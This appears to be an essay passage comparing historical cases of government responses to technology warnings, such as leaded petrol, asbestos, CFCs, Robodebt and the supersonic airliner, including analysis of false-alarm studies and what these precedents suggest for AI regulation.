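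Congress refused further money for an American supersonic airliner in March 1971, after public hearings on the noise, the cost and possible damage to the atmosphere. The Senate voted 51 to 46, and by then the government had spent about $1 billion. Britain and France completed their own supersonic airliner, Concorde, but only 14 entered commercial service, and the two governments never recovered their investment. This suggests Congress made the right financial decision. The environmental case is less clear, because scientists' estimates of the effect on ozone changed repeatedly over the following decade.

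| Technology | First credible warning | Who had the knowledge | The state's part | Correction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | University scientists and the makers | Allowed it after a short review | Nearly gone in the US by 1986 | 824m IQ points in the US, from all lead |
| Asbestos | 1898 | Factory inspectors | Allowed it and bought it | British ban complete in 1999 | Over 5,000 British deaths a year |
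| CFCs | 1974 | University chemists | Allowed them; paid for monitoring | Treaty in 1987 | Ozone over Antarctica may not recover until about 2066 |
| Light-water reactor | None of harm; rival designs known in the 1950s | Reactor engineers | Paid for the first plants | None | Unknown |
| Robodebt | 2014 | Government lawyers | Designed and ran it | Ended in 2019 | A$1.76bn in unlawful claims |
| Dutch childcare checks | 2017 at the latest | A staff lawyer and the ombudsman | Designed and ran them | Inquiry in 2020; compensation continues | Over 40,000 parents harmed |
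| Genetic engineering | 1974 | The researchers | Paid for it and set rules | Rules relaxed from 1978 | A few years' delay to some research |
| US supersonic airliner | 1964 | Residents and government reviewers | Paid for most of it | Cancelled in 1971 | About $1bn |

### Unknown, or known and ignored

A government needs different remedies for harms that nobody knows about and for harms that people in authority ignore. Nobody knew in 1930 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and regulators who assessed them carefully would almost certainly have approved them. Long-term monitoring, scientists free to follow an odd idea, and an industry that could change its product all helped. In the asbestos and Robodebt cases, the government's own staff identified the problem early. Better forecasting would have added little, because the people who could act did not respond. The same happened with genetic discrimination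 and workplace monitoring in the United States, where researchers warned of the problems long before legislators acted, if they acted at all.

Leaded petrol does not fit neatly into either group. People already knew that lead was a poison, and the deaths of 1924 showed that the additive could kill, but the damage to children at ordinary exposures was discovered later. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, there was no convincing evidence until 1979 that fairly low levels of lead reduce IQ, so Hamilton could not have cited that loss in 1925. Researchers might well have found it decades sooner if someone other than the lead industry had funded the work, as the committee of 1926 had recommended.

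Some ignorance therefore results from decisions about who does research, and a government can reduce it by paying for independent studies and requiring companies to share data. When governments ignore warnings, legal duties are needed instead. If Australian law had required ministers to publish legal advice on any automated system before launch, the averaging of incomes would have been much harder to defend. The cases give some support to the premise that governments commit to technologies before studying their effects, but much less to the idea that officials' lack of technical knowledge was the main cause.

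Ignored warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. In 1925 officials heard Hamilton's warning alongside reassurances from other scientists. In those years they also heard warnings about things that turned out to be safe, and a fair test has to include those false alarms.

### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency has published two volumes of case studies on official responses to early warnings. The second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), acknowledges that in most of the cases people gave warnings and governments did nothing. By the agency's own count, only five of its 34 case studies describe precautionary action. While preparing the first volume, the editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

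In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, Hansen and Tickner tried to fill that gap. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as overreactions by regulators. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

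Only four of the 88 cases were false alarms on which the government had acted. The US government planned in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. It required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, was slow to allow food irradiation, and encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease that did not return. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In most of the rest, regulators had not acted on the alarm, or a critic had considered only one of several risks.

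Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. The four false alarms are odd evidence for this, since two concern a vaccination campaign and a planting decision, not limits on a technology. The result also depends heavily on the third of cases that remain unsettled, roughly 29. If all of these involved regulation and later proved harmless, there would be about 33 false alarms and 29 real risks.

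The method comes from Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they labelled many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm. For instance, they treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. Cox argued that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why Hansen et al. found so few false alarms.

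The requirement for government action also leaves out some harmful mistakes. British parents vaccinated fewer children during the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, but Hansen and Tickner exclude the scare because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. They also don't count nuclear power as a false alarm, because accidents and waste are real risks. That is reasonable, but people can still be too cautious about a real risk if the alternative is worse. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's nuclear closures after 2011 caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because power companies burned more coal.

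Other lists give very different results. *Forecasting global climate change* (2015), a chapter by writers who reject alarm over global warming, lists 26 environmental alarms from the past two centuries. It classifies all 26 as wrong, and government action as harmful in 20 cases and beneficial in none. The list contains no correct warnings, although asbestos and ozone loss were available to its compilers, so the result reflects how they chose and judged the cases more than how accurate alarms are in general.

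Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* summarises the sociologist Allan Mazur's study of a more convincing sample, 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had compiled them in a 1977 book, when many of the outcomes were still unknown. With nearly thirty more years of evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised institution than from a campaign group or a government official. The amount of publicity made no difference. The sample still omits dangers that caused no public argument at the time.

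Selection bias explains much of the disagreement between the lists. Suppose companies introduce 1,000 technologies without studying their effects, 20 prove seriously harmful, and a historian picks ten of those 20 as case studies. On that list, every unstudied technology caused serious harm, although only 2% of the 1,000 did. Harmless technologies such as the zip fastener rarely get case studies. Lists can also understate harm. A historian listing harmless inventions in 1970 would probably have included CFCs, which had been in use for forty years and seemed safe. When a government cancels a technology, historians can't learn what effects it would have had.

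These cases therefore cannot be used to estimate the probability that AI will cause serious harm. They are better evidence of how dangerous technologies cause harm and how long governments take to respond. Even this evidence is incomplete, because nobody could have recorded a technology that destroyed civilisation.

### How AI compares

AI most resembles leaded petrol in who controls the evidence. The companies that build the leading models know the most about them and pay for much of the research, and governments usually need their consent to test the models. "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, points out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. It argues that governments should first adopt rules that produce evidence about AI, such as duties to register models and report incidents.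 The comparison with leaded petrol is imperfect, because several AI developers have publicly warned about their own products, which the makers of leaded petrol never did.

Those warnings make AI look more like genetic engineering in 1974. In a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace studied Asilomar as a possible precedent for dealing with a new technology's risks years in advance. But the scientists at Asilomar mostly worked in public institutions, and the NIH could impose rules on them through their grants. Berg wrote in 2008 that a similar meeting would be harder to hold because by then many researchers worked for companies with commercial interests to protect. This obstacle is even greater in AI, where the leading laboratories are private and need little from public research agencies.

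AI also lacks some of the features that allowed the CFC problem to be corrected quickly. A few companies dominate the most advanced models, as a few dominated CFCs, but DuPont could replace one refrigerant with another and keep its customers. A laboratory that stopped developing stronger models would have no equivalent substitute to sell. Ozone is a single quantity that instruments can measure, whereas economists cannot agree on how many jobs AI has eliminated. Governments can stop factories from making more CFCs, but they cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

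Robodebt is the most useful precedent for public agencies. Holmes recommended that Australia create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services and consider a body to monitor and audit it. AI would make some failures harder to find, because a claimant cannot recalculate a neural network's output by hand, as anyone could with Robodebt's sums. An agency that uses a neural network therefore has more reason to keep staff who can review a case from the beginning, and to suspend recovery of a disputed debt until they have reviewed it.

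The lock-in comparison applies mainly to hardware. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) that some research ideas succeed because they suit the available chips and software, not because they are better. Today's neural networks run on processors descended from chips for video games, much as most nuclear power stations use designs descended from submarine reactors. A government that fills its data centres with those processors makes it slightly harder for other approaches to catch up. However, a reactor can run for sixty years, while AI processors are out of date within a few years. Governments can therefore support an alternative each time they replace their processors.

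Congress could stop the American supersonic airliner because the government was paying for most of it. European governments will have similar power over the planned AI gigafactories until they sign contracts to buy computing time. No legislature can stop OpenAI or Anthropic by withdrawing funding, because neither company depends on public money.
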